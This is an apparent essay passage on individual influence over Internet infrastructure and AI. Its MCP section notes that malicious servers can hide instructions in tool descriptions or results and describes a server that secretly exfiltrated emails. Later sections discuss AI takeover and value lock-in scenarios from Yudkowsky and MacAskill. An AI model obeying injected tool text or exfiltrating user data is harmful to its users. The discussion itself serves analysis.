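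*Jon Postel's papers* (Carpenter, 2025) reproduces the recollections of John Gilmore, whose group had built a registry for seven new domain endings. Gilmore recalled that Postel expected Network Solutions to refuse to add them. Gilmore had a stake in the outcome, but his account is compatible with Crocker's, since both describe an attempt to make the other servers independent of one company.

Two days after Postel's email, the US government published a plan to transfer the name system to a private non-profit corporation. The government had been consulting on this since July 1997, so the plan can't have originated with the test. A revised version in June 1998 led to the creation of ICANN. Postel died that October, and Gilmore's group never got to run its seven domain endings.

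Postel had great influence over the root only while the operators, and the government behind some of them, accepted his requests. Operators could easily change where a server copied its file, so they could also easily undo the change. IANA had disclaimed much of this power less than a year earlier. When a company sued to have its own domain endings added, IANA replied that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create endings without a consensus of the Internet community. The government's National Science Foundation then told Network Solutions not to add any, and Network Solutions obeyed.

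Postel had a more lasting effect through a decision that few people contested. He based national domain endings such as .fr on an existing international list of two-letter country codes, so IANA did not have to judge which territories were countries. The domain name system still uses that list.

### How concentrated the Web has become

The Web now relies on a few companies to deliver pages, answer lookups of site names and issue certificates. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) measured this dependence using data from May 2023, recording which company performed each function for the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries.

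Their index compares each country with an imaginary one where every site has its own provider:

S = (a₁/C)² + (a₂/C)² + … + (aₙ/C)² − 1/C

Here C is the number of sites and a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers using each provider. If three providers serve 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the sites, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With 10,000 sites, the last term subtracts only 0.0001. The result is almost exactly the chance that two sites picked at random share a provider. Squaring makes large providers count for much more than small ones, so the provider with half the sites contributes about two-thirds of the total.

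| Country | Share of the largest host | Index for hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand (most concentrated) | 60% | 0.355 |
| United States (median) | 29% | 0.136 |
| Iran (least concentrated) | 14% | 0.041 |

American competition authorities, which use nearly the same formula, consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 0.18. The average over the 150 countries was 0.143 for hosting and 0.138 for name service. Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon was the largest. The researchers could see only which company delivered a site's pages, so its files may have been stored elsewhere. In Indonesia, Cloudflare also provided name service for 65 per cent of popular sites. The hosting and name service figures overlap, because Cloudflare usually requires sites it delivers to use its name service.

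Akiwate and colleagues counted over 12,000 hosting providers but only 45 certificate authorities. The second number is small mainly because the popular browsers trust few authorities, nearly all of them in the United States. Browser makers therefore hold a control point, since they can put a certificate authority out of business by ceasing to trust it.

A high index means that one company's failure would affect many sites at once. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare made many websites, including X and ChatGPT, unreachable for several hours. The outage doesn't show that Cloudflare could have made those sites adopt a policy they disliked, since a site can usually change hosts within days. However, thousands of sites trying to leave at once might struggle to find room elsewhere.

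A government can also have control where the concentration index is low. In Iran, domestic companies hosted 65 per cent of popular sites. If a government can give orders to all such companies, it can control the sites they host even when no single company is large.

### Twitter and Starlink

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion and made himself its only director. Within months he dismissed most of the staff, restored many banned accounts and ended free access for outside programs. He also began selling the badge that had marked accounts whose identity Twitter had checked. In 2023 he renamed the platform X.

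Advertisers reacted faster than courts. Advertising revenue had fallen by about half by July 2023, according to Musk. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide after X refused to suspend certain accounts and closed its local office. X then complied and paid its fines, and the court restored access in October. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it considered the paid badge deceptive.

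Some users left X for competitors. Meta launched Threads in July 2023 and reported over 400 million monthly users two years later. Bluesky, which runs on an open protocol, had about 40 million accounts by late 2025. But many journalists and politicians stayed on X because the people they wanted to reach were still there.

Musk steered Twitter. His main changes were deliberate and large, they remain in place, and few other buyers would have made them. His effect on the rest of the Internet is harder to assess. He probably brought more new users to open social networks than their own advocates ever had, although he had no reason to want this.

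Elon Musk's control over Starlink, the satellite Internet service of his company SpaceX, gave him power over military operations. Ukraine came to depend on Starlink after Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian forces wanted to use it to guide naval drones in an attack on Russian ships in Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off the coverage. He then corrected himself, saying that there had been no coverage near Crimea and that Musk had refused an urgent request to turn it on. Musk said he feared being complicit in a major escalation of the war.

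Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk's refusal over Crimea is well established. It blocked that use of the network but gave him no comparable power over how the war developed.

Governments have since tried to make the service less dependent on Musk's personal decisions. In 2023 the US Defense Department contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink for Ukraine, and European governments have funded alternatives. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine began allowing only registered terminals to work in Ukraine, to cut off Russian troops who had acquired terminals. Ukraine still relies on Starlink because the nearest competitor has several hundred satellites, while Starlink has thousands.

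### Who owns the updates for WordPress

WordPress, which runs about two-fifths of all websites, is free software that anyone may copy and change. Its co-founder Matt Mullenweg still has power over it because he runs Automattic, a company with commercial rights to the WordPress trademark, and controls WordPress.org, from which sites download updates and add-ons by default.

In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly accused WP Engine, a large hosting company, of profiting from WordPress while contributing little to it. Automattic asked WP Engine for 8 per cent of its revenue, in money or staff time. WP Engine refused, and on 25 September Mullenweg blocked it from WordPress.org. Websites hosted by WP Engine stayed online but could no longer fetch updates, including security fixes, in the normal way.

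He lifted the block for a few days, then reinstated it. WP Engine set up its own way to deliver updates and sued on 2 October. Ten days later WordPress.org took over the directory page of Advanced Custom Fields, a WP Engine add-on with over two million installations, and replaced the add-on with a modified version. WordPress.org also required people logging in to tick a box stating that they had no connection with WP Engine.

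In December a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order requiring Mullenweg and Automattic to restore WP Engine's access and give back the add-on's page. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some of WP Engine's claims but let others proceed, and in October Automattic countersued over trademarks.

Mullenweg could disrupt WP Engine's customers within hours because their software contacted WordPress.org by default. But the block didn't get Automattic the payment it had asked for, and it gave other companies a reason to build alternatives. In June 2025, a group of WordPress developers working with the Linux Foundation released a system for distributing add-ons from many sources. WordPress still uses WordPress.org by default, so site owners have to opt in to the alternative.

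### One address holder against a registry

The holder of a control point can also be vulnerable to a single opponent. AFRINIC, the address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, is a company incorporated in Mauritius. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* reports that from 2013 AFRINIC issued 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng. IPv4 addresses have stayed valuable because IPv6 has spread slowly, and at $20 each these would be worth about $126 million.

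In 2021 AFRINIC tried to take back Cloud Innovation's addresses. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) traces the conflict to a disagreement over whether holders may use AFRINIC's addresses outside its region. Cloud Innovation got a court order that stopped the recovery, and many more lawsuits followed. The numbered list in AFRINIC's *Court Cases*, which also includes suits by other companies, had reached 26 by early November 2021. A court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for a time, and from 2022 the registry had no functioning board.

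ISPA's *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025), a briefing by South African Internet providers, reports that a court-appointed receiver held an AFRINIC board election in June 2025 and annulled it after complaints of fraud. In July, Cloud Innovation asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to wind up AFRINIC. AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025) states that the company wanted to choose the liquidator. AFRINIC's members elected a board in September.

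AFRINIC is working again but could still be wound up. Its new chief executive will take over on 1 January 2027, according to *Who manages the infrastructure powering Africa's digital future?* (Otieno, 2026). The winding-up petition may return to court in February, but CircleID's source for that date is an unnamed judge, and no published order confirms it.

The two sides also dispute whether Cloud Innovation is a full member of AFRINIC as a company, a status that can carry votes on who directs it. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that Cloud Innovation's name appeared on the official company register with an entry dated 9 October 2026. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025. AFRINIC points to an oral ruling eight days later that described Cloud Innovation as simply a "resource member", and its receiver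 has demanded that the registrar remove the entry.

AFRINIC describes "a relentless barrage of legal warfare" that has cost it millions of dollars. Cloud Innovation argues that it is protecting its rights, and that a court-supervised handover would keep the region's networks safe. Whoever is right, a registry that can reclaim millions of addresses in use also has drastic power, and some appeal to a court is a reasonable check on it.

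Existing networks kept running throughout, because routers forward packets without involving AFRINIC. Otieno, who works for AFRINIC, says the harm fell on operators who wanted to expand, with small providers waiting longest. Cloud Innovation still has its addresses more than five years after AFRINIC first tried to reclaim them, so it has been very successful at blocking the registry. It has not shown that it can write the registry's rules, although a liquidator of its choice or a vote on directors might bring it closer to doing so.

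### A volunteer's account

AFRINIC's opponent acted openly, through the courts. In 2024 somebody almost gained secret access to many servers by taking over maintenance of xz, a small data-compression library that most versions of Linux include. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years.

From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful fixes. Other accounts, probably false ones, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish new versions. Two versions published in early 2024 contained hidden code that would have let its author into many of the servers that installed them.

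Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code because remote logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on 29 March 2024. By then the altered versions had reached test releases of several Linux systems but few of the releases that companies rely on. The makers of those systems went back to earlier versions within days. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

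The attacker spent over two years on ordinary maintenance to gain this position and lost it within hours of Freund's announcement. The access would have been very useful for spying or sabotage, but only while it stayed secret. Freund found it largely by luck, so this failure is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

### Why it is easier to disrupt than to steer

Someone who holds a control point can act before anyone else can respond. But an unwelcome change will last only if others keep using the system, and they will do so only while leaving would be worse for them.

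Suppose a platform's owner makes a change that harms each user by 40 units, but leaving would harm a user by 100 because everyone they know is still there, so nobody leaves. If the harm from leaving falls by 1 unit for every 1 per cent of users who have already left, the remaining users stay until 60 per cent have gone, and then they leave too. The owner can therefore ignore many complaints without consequence and may not know how close the limit is. Real users differ, so some leave early, as they did from Twitter, while others may never leave.

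The root server operators could easily stop following Postel, so he could move the DNS root only as far as they and the government would allow. Musk and Mullenweg had more freedom because their users had more to lose by leaving. Courts limited both men before their users did.

This may underrate platform owners, because most people never change a default. The browser makers' cookie defaults and WhatsApp's switch to encryption each affected a large part of the world's Internet users. The effects lasted, and in WhatsApp's case they were exactly what its owners intended.

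The objection is largely correct. Platform owners can steer, most reliably when a default inconveniences users little or goes unnoticed. They have less freedom when a change hurts someone able to resist, as Google discovered when advertisers and a regulator opposed its plan for Chrome's cookies. Their power is also usually limited to their own platform. Musk could decide what X recommended to its users, but not what Threads recommended.

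It is hard for an individual to gain a position from which to steer the Internet. Twitter cost $44 billion, and a browser with a billion users would be about as hard to acquire. A volunteer can become the maintainer of a small software library after a few years of work, and thousands of products may depend on that library. But if the maintainer openly took it in a direction its users disliked, they would soon either keep using the old version or copy the code and develop it themselves.

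## New protocols for AI agents and AI crawlers

A new protocol has few users who might object to changes, so its designers should be able to change it more easily than the maintainer of an established library could change the library, at least for a while. Companies have recently begun to adopt protocols for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. Observers can watch the early period of these protocols as it happens, while historians of TCP/IP have to reconstruct that period.

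### One tool call

The most widely used agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Without a common protocol, the makers of 10 applications and 1,000 tools might have to write 10,000 separate connections. With a common protocol, they add support once to each application and each tool, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, recalls being annoyed at having to copy code and documents into Claude, the company's AI model, and then copy the answers out. He and a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, decided to solve this with a protocol, and together they designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), they modelled it on an existing protocol for code editors.

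The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a small program that offers the tool to others. The AI application contains a client, which communicates with servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, uses a weather service as its example:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. One entry has the name "get_weather", a short description in English, and a note that the tool needs a city name or zip code.
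3. The application gives this list to the language model, along with the user's question about the weather in New York.
4. The model chooses the tool and fills in "New York" as the location.
5. The client sends the request to the server, ideally after giving the user a chance to refuse.
6. The server looks up the weather and returns a few words of text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
7. The client passes the text to the model, which uses it to write an answer.

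The model can work out from the tool's description when to call it, so nobody has to program it to use this tool. But a model receives everything as text and cannot reliably tell which text to trust, so a malicious server can hide instructions in a description or a result. A server can also misuse the data it handles. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that worked normally for 15 versions and then started secretly copying users' emails to an outside address.

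### Fifteen months to 70,000 servers

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, offered ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive and Slack. Anthropic's desktop application already contained a client, so anyone who wrote a server immediately had potential users.

OpenAI announced support for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, even though Anthropic was its best-funded startup rival, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). By December, developers were downloading the official software kits over 97 million times a month. The maintainers' blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), put monthly downloads at close to half a billion in July 2026.

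Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, and note that the Internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. The comparison makes MCP's growth look more impressive than it is, because a programmer can write a simple server in an afternoon. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) gives a count of only 10,000 active servers. Download counts also overstate adoption, since automated systems may fetch the same software kit many times.

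Without MCP, someone else would probably have published a protocol for tools before long. IBM released a protocol for communication between agents in March 2025, and Google released another, Agent2Agent, a month later. Neither did quite the same job as MCP, but large companies were working on related problems. Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers may therefore have brought a common protocol forward by only a year or two. Any more lasting influence they have will come from design choices that someone else would have made differently.

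### Two leaders for life

Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who both work for Anthropic, are MCP's lead maintainers. They hold the position for life unless they step down, as Spahr-Summers has done. Under MCP's governance rules, the lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers, six others who vote on changes to the specification. Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it.

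In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The new foundation's charter allows at most eight platinum members, and it has eight: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Platinum membership costs $350,000, according to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025). For three years, the charter also lets Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each veto changes to it, because they contributed the first projects.

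| | IETF | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | Ten contributors drawn by lot | Lead maintainers choose core maintainers | Each platinum member appoints one board member, and gold members share one |
| Usual term | Two years | Life for lead maintainers, no limit for core maintainers | Platinum members keep their seats while they belong |
| How participants can remove a leader | Petition, then a recall committee drawn by lot | No procedure | No procedure |

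The donation mainly settled who owned the name. Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that "on the governance side, little has changed", but that Anthropic could no longer use the trademark to close the project to others. This protection is useful, given how Automattic used its trademark rights in the WordPress dispute.

The maintainers defend the hierarchy by saying that they already made decisions this way and that other open-source projects, such as the programming language Python, have similar hierarchies. They assign positions to individuals rather than companies to prevent any organisation from capturing the project, according to the governance proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). But Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight platinum companies. PyTorch, which has a similar hierarchy, lets a large majority of its core maintainers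 remove the lead maintainer.

Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing these powers, and they accept that concentrated control might improve security, since two people can impose an unpopular fix faster than a committee can agree on one. Dissatisfied developers can copy MCP and start a rival, but most of the companies that could make it succeed already support MCP through the foundation. The foundation also took in Agent2Agent in August 2026. By then, over 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026).

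### What is already hard to change

An AI application needs permission to use a private service, such as a company's calendar. From March 2025, MCP handled this with Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application registers itself when it first connects to the service. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set this up safely. In November 2025 the maintainers began to prefer another method, in which the application publishes its details at a web address where the service can check them.

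The maintainers kept the old method as a fallback so that existing servers and applications would still work together. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, who tested servers that ask for authorisation and found a flaw involving the old method in 96.6 per cent of them. Some of these flaws let attackers intercept the codes that grant access. In July 2026 the maintainers formally marked the old method for removal in a future version, but it still works.

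A second problem concerns servers that run on the user's computer. The application starts such a server with a command from a settings file, and the official software kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it. In April 2026 the company OX Security pointed out that anyone who could alter the file could run any program. One proposed fix was for applications to start only verified servers, each with a published description of what it would run.

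Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol assumes that the settings file is trustworthy, so the developers of each application are responsible for protecting it. The maintainers then updated their security policy to make this clearer.

The reply has some merit, because people take a similar risk whenever they install software from a stranger. But it leaves thousands of developers to solve the problem separately. The proposed fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a description and the applications could check it. Bucknall and colleagues expect such a change to become harder to coordinate as MCP spreads.

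Yet three months later the maintainers changed the core of the protocol and accepted that older software would break. Previously a client opened a session, and the server gave it an identifier to repeat with every request. A popular service running on many machines had to send each client back to the same machine or let all the machines share a record of sessions. In the new version each request contains everything a server needs, so any machine can answer it. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, this "needed a clean break", which the maintainers do not intend to repeat.

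The large cloud companies had asked for the change because sessions made it hard to serve millions of users. Switching makes server operators' own work easier, whereas much of the benefit of verified local servers would have gone to people using badly protected applications. This difference in incentives may explain why only one of the two disruptive changes succeeded. But the new specification doesn't show how many existing servers have switched, and the old versions could stay in use for years.

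The same revision also requires the maintainers to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP previously had no formal policy for removing features, so a change could arrive without warning. The new rule gives companies more reason to build on MCP, but the maintainers lose some of the freedom they had early on.

### A request to crawlers

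Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically, usually to copy them for a search engine or, more recently, for training AI models. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed a way for website owners to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The owner puts a text file called robots.txt on the site, listing crawlers by name and the pages each should not visit. Crawler developers could support it with a few lines of code, and at the time there were few of them to persuade.

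No standards body approved Koster's convention for 28 years, but the main search engines followed it. In 2022 the IETF published it as RFC 9309, which Koster wrote with three Google engineers. Under the RFC, the file is still a request that crawlers can ignore. Koster wanted to keep crawlers from overloading websites and visiting pages that site owners wanted left alone. By the tests of intention, size and persistence, he steered the Web, though somebody else would probably have proposed something similar within a few years.

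Site owners were happy to admit most search crawlers because they received visitors in return, which gave search engines a reason to cooperate. AI products weaken this exchange. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The searches that produce summaries may differ from others, so Pew did not claim the summaries caused the whole gap.

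Many site owners responded by changing their robots.txt files. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to over a quarter among the most actively maintained sites in several AI training collections. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website-building systems and search optimisation tools generate at least a tenth of robots.txt files. The companies behind these tools can therefore control part of what many sites ask of AI developers.

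Tests of whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt have given mixed results. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, complied with the file. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested three versions of the file. One set a 30-second delay between pages, another allowed access only to certain pages, and the third disallowed most crawlers from the entire site. On a scale where 1 is full compliance, AI search crawlers scored between 0.348 and 0.895.

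These scores can overstate compliance, because a crawler that visits once an hour obeys a 30-second delay even if it never reads the file. The researchers therefore also recorded how each crawler behaved when the file did not ask for a delay. Some violations may come from programs using another crawler's name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes earlier research that found moderate compliance by AI crawlers and attributed some violations to such programs. The two sets of results may also differ because one covers crawlers run by large, well-known organisations, which have reputations to protect.

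Even if every crawler obeyed it, Koster's file would distinguish only between crawlers, not between uses of what they copy. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and for search, so a newspaper can refuse the first and admit the second. If a company uses one crawler for both, the newspaper has to accept both uses or refuse both. Newer files could express such choices, but few sites have adopted them. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a search of a large web archive that found one of them, TDMRep, on only 45 hosts.

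### Back to square one

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to fill this gap. The group planned two standards: a vocabulary for saying how AI systems may use a page, and a way to attach those words to the page. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that both were due in August 2025, and that in September the group postponed the deadline by a year. A final round of comments on its proposals had failed, and an IETF meeting summary described the group as "back to square one".

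Participants couldn't agree on how to define the terms. One proposal put search in a broader category called AI output, so a site that refused AI output would by default have refused search too. The group agreed to separate the two but still disputed other terms, and by March 2026 it had removed many of the most contentious ones. The April 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026) still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus. By late July, a month before the new deadline, the draft on attaching preferences had expired.

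A finished vocabulary would still be only a request, and companies could ignore it as most of them ignored Do Not Track.

### When early influence ends

A technology's age is a poor guide to how easily people can change it. MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol 20 months after its release, but three months earlier Anthropic had declined a security fix that every local server's author would have had to implement. Robots.txt was almost 30 years old when AI training raised a new question about it, but no single engineer got another chance like Koster's. Publishers and AI companies both had money at stake by the time the IETF began to write an answer.

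These two cases suggest that individuals and small groups can easily steer a protocol only until the people who would have to act on a change stand to lose from it. That point can come after decades or before anyone has written a rule. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, however, and parts of MCP may stay flexible for longer because a language model can read a tool's new description and adjust its requests, whereas someone would have to rewrite an ordinary program. Sign-in methods and starting local servers still depend on ordinary code, so they don't benefit from this.

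Even while MCP was easy to change, most people had little say in it. Anyone could propose a change, but the proposals that reshaped its core came from companies with millions of users. Outsiders may do better by building something that needs no change to the protocol. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a free service that automatically checks and certifies MCP servers, similar to what Let's Encrypt did for websites. A small group could start one without asking the lead maintainers, but would need their help to make the official software kits warn users about uncertified servers.

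## Steering AI by building it

MCP's designers chose how an AI model requests a weather report from a server. How the model uses that report, and what else it will do, depends mainly on the company that trained it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought they could make advanced AI safer by building it themselves. Hardly anyone could have planned to make the Internet safer this way, because no single organisation builds it.

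### Everyone, a majority or a few

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early case for relying on a small, well-funded group. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he classified plans for reducing a danger by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

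He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, although people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed after decades of work, if the campaigners are lucky and the public is ready to listen, but he warned that history books concentrate on the few movements that achieved something. He found local strategies the most plausible, because raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing global politics.

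The Internet has examples near both ends of this scale. Removing IPv4 would require nearly everyone to take part, while a small group could build Let's Encrypt largely on its own.

According to Yudkowsky, the strategy that could work for AI depends on how powerful a single system could become. He calls an AI "Friendly" if it reliably acts in humanity's interest.

| Strategy | What would have to be true |
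|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and many Friendly AIs can protect people from a few others |
| Easy local | The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can stop any number of others |
| Difficult local | The first AI past some threshold could wipe out humanity if it is not Friendly, and could prevent later disasters if it is |
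| Unanimous | One AI could wipe out humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more |

Yudkowsky thought people should prepare for the difficult local case, because an AI that could improve itself might suddenly become far more capable. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, the expected total from one improvement is about 1,700 before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. A tiny difference between two projects could therefore determine which one pulled ahead of everybody else.

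In that case someone would have to build a Friendly AI only once, but they would have to succeed on the first attempt and before anyone else built a powerful AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky argued that preparing for this would also help if progress turned out to be gradual, much as a bridge designed for trucks can carry cars.

According to the same chapter, builders have less power to prevent a technology than to advance one. Yudkowsky classed speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian strategy. Stopping a technology altogether, he wrote, usually required unanimity. He later changed his recommendation and, in a 2023 article for Time, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs, because he no longer believed anyone was on course to solve the technical problem in time.

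### From a document to every user

A frontier AI developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This produces a model that can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of treating the person who uses it. The company shapes that behaviour in later training, which works roughly as follows:

1. A small team writes a document describing how the model should behave.
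2. Engineers use the document to prepare example conversations and instructions for graders, who may be people or other AI models.
3. The model produces many answers, and the graders score them.
4. A program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The company tests the model and installs it on its servers, where users' next messages go to the new version.

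Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a similar one called the Model Spec. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, led the drafting of the constitution's January 2026 version and wrote most of the text, and a handful of colleagues wrote other parts. Askell and her colleagues worked for the company that would train the model, whereas the author of an IETF standard depends on other organisations to adopt it.

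A developer can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, by editing the written instructions that accompany each user's message. In May 2025 Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to these instructions and soon reversed it.

Users have some ways to resist a developer's changes to its models. Business customers can often keep an older version for months. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people had grown attached to, with GPT-5. After protests it restored the old model for paying users within days, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. With open-weight models, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have.

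A frontier AI developer has the kind of power over its product that Musk had over Twitter after he bought it. AI models also write software, give advice and increasingly act for their users, so changing their behaviour may affect much more than what people read.

### How the effects could last

Steering requires a lasting effect, so an instruction that a company removes after a day does not count. The best-known argument that AI could make some choices last extraordinarily long comes from William MacAskill, one of the philosophers behind the significance, persistence and contingency framework. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he responds to the objection that, except for human extinction, the effects of almost everything we do will fade over very long periods.

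MacAskill doubts that extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody here did. Extinction would therefore partly determine who lives in this region of space, which political events might also determine.

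He argues that past rulers lost control because they died, their successors wanted different things, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, might remove these causes of change. MacAskill lists seven mechanisms. Four of them would give people more control over the future:

- AGI systems could enforce a law or constitution indefinitely.
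- People, or digital copies of them, could live and hold power without a natural limit.
- People could design the values of the AIs and children who come after them.
- Individuals could fix their own beliefs so that no later evidence changed them.

The remaining three conditions would leave fewer events to disrupt their plans. Civilisation could run out of major inventions to make, one group could come to dominate the world, or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. He thinks defence might have this advantage in settled star systems, so the first settlers could keep them for as long as they wished.

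Enforcing a constitution is the mechanism closest to what AI developers do now. A dominant government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then give it authority over the military and police. The government would store copies of the AGI's original weights in several places. As the working versions learned and changed, it could run an original copy to check whether they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

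A government would not need perfect control at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The argument holds only if their risk of losing power keeps falling. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or over 10,000 years, and will eventually fall. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

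MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, by about a third. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

The economist Robin Hanson had criticised an earlier version of these ideas in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson pointed out that a thing can last for ever without keeping the same values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it, and it decays as the systems around it change.

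Hanson also saw no reason why immortality should put one party in charge, since a world full of competing immortals is easy to imagine. In his view the only scenario in the book that might produce permanent control was one in which a single AI rapidly became more capable than all of humanity, and he thought that unlikely. (He added that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.)

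Hanson was more worried about MacAskill's remedy, which was to have institutions strong enough to slow change and limit competition while people worked out which values were best. Hanson replied that such powerful institutions could themselves fix one set of values in place, probably sooner than open competition would.

MacAskill's later essay partly answers the point about changing values. An AGI institution could compare itself with its original weights, whereas a firm has no exact copy of its founder to consult. That would help only if the designers had given the original the values they intended, and if whoever held power still wanted to obey it. The essay is a weaker answer to Hanson's doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to impose their values on everyone else.

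### If one company stepped back

The capabilities of published models give some idea of how far ahead a developer gets. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

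This is the opposite of what one would expect if somebody had crossed Yudkowsky's threshold. It also suggests that each company is easy to replace. If a capability will matter for 20 years and its developer brings it forward by seven weeks, the contingency is 0.7 per cent.

But a model's time in the lead is only a rough guide to how long its developer's absence would have delayed everyone else. Suppose company A leads in January with a score of 150, and a model with a score of 151 overtakes it seven weeks later. If the new model comes from company B, B could have supplied something as good within seven weeks. If the new model is also A's, and B does not reach 150 until June, A's absence would have delayed that level of capability by about five months, even though A's first model led for only seven weeks.

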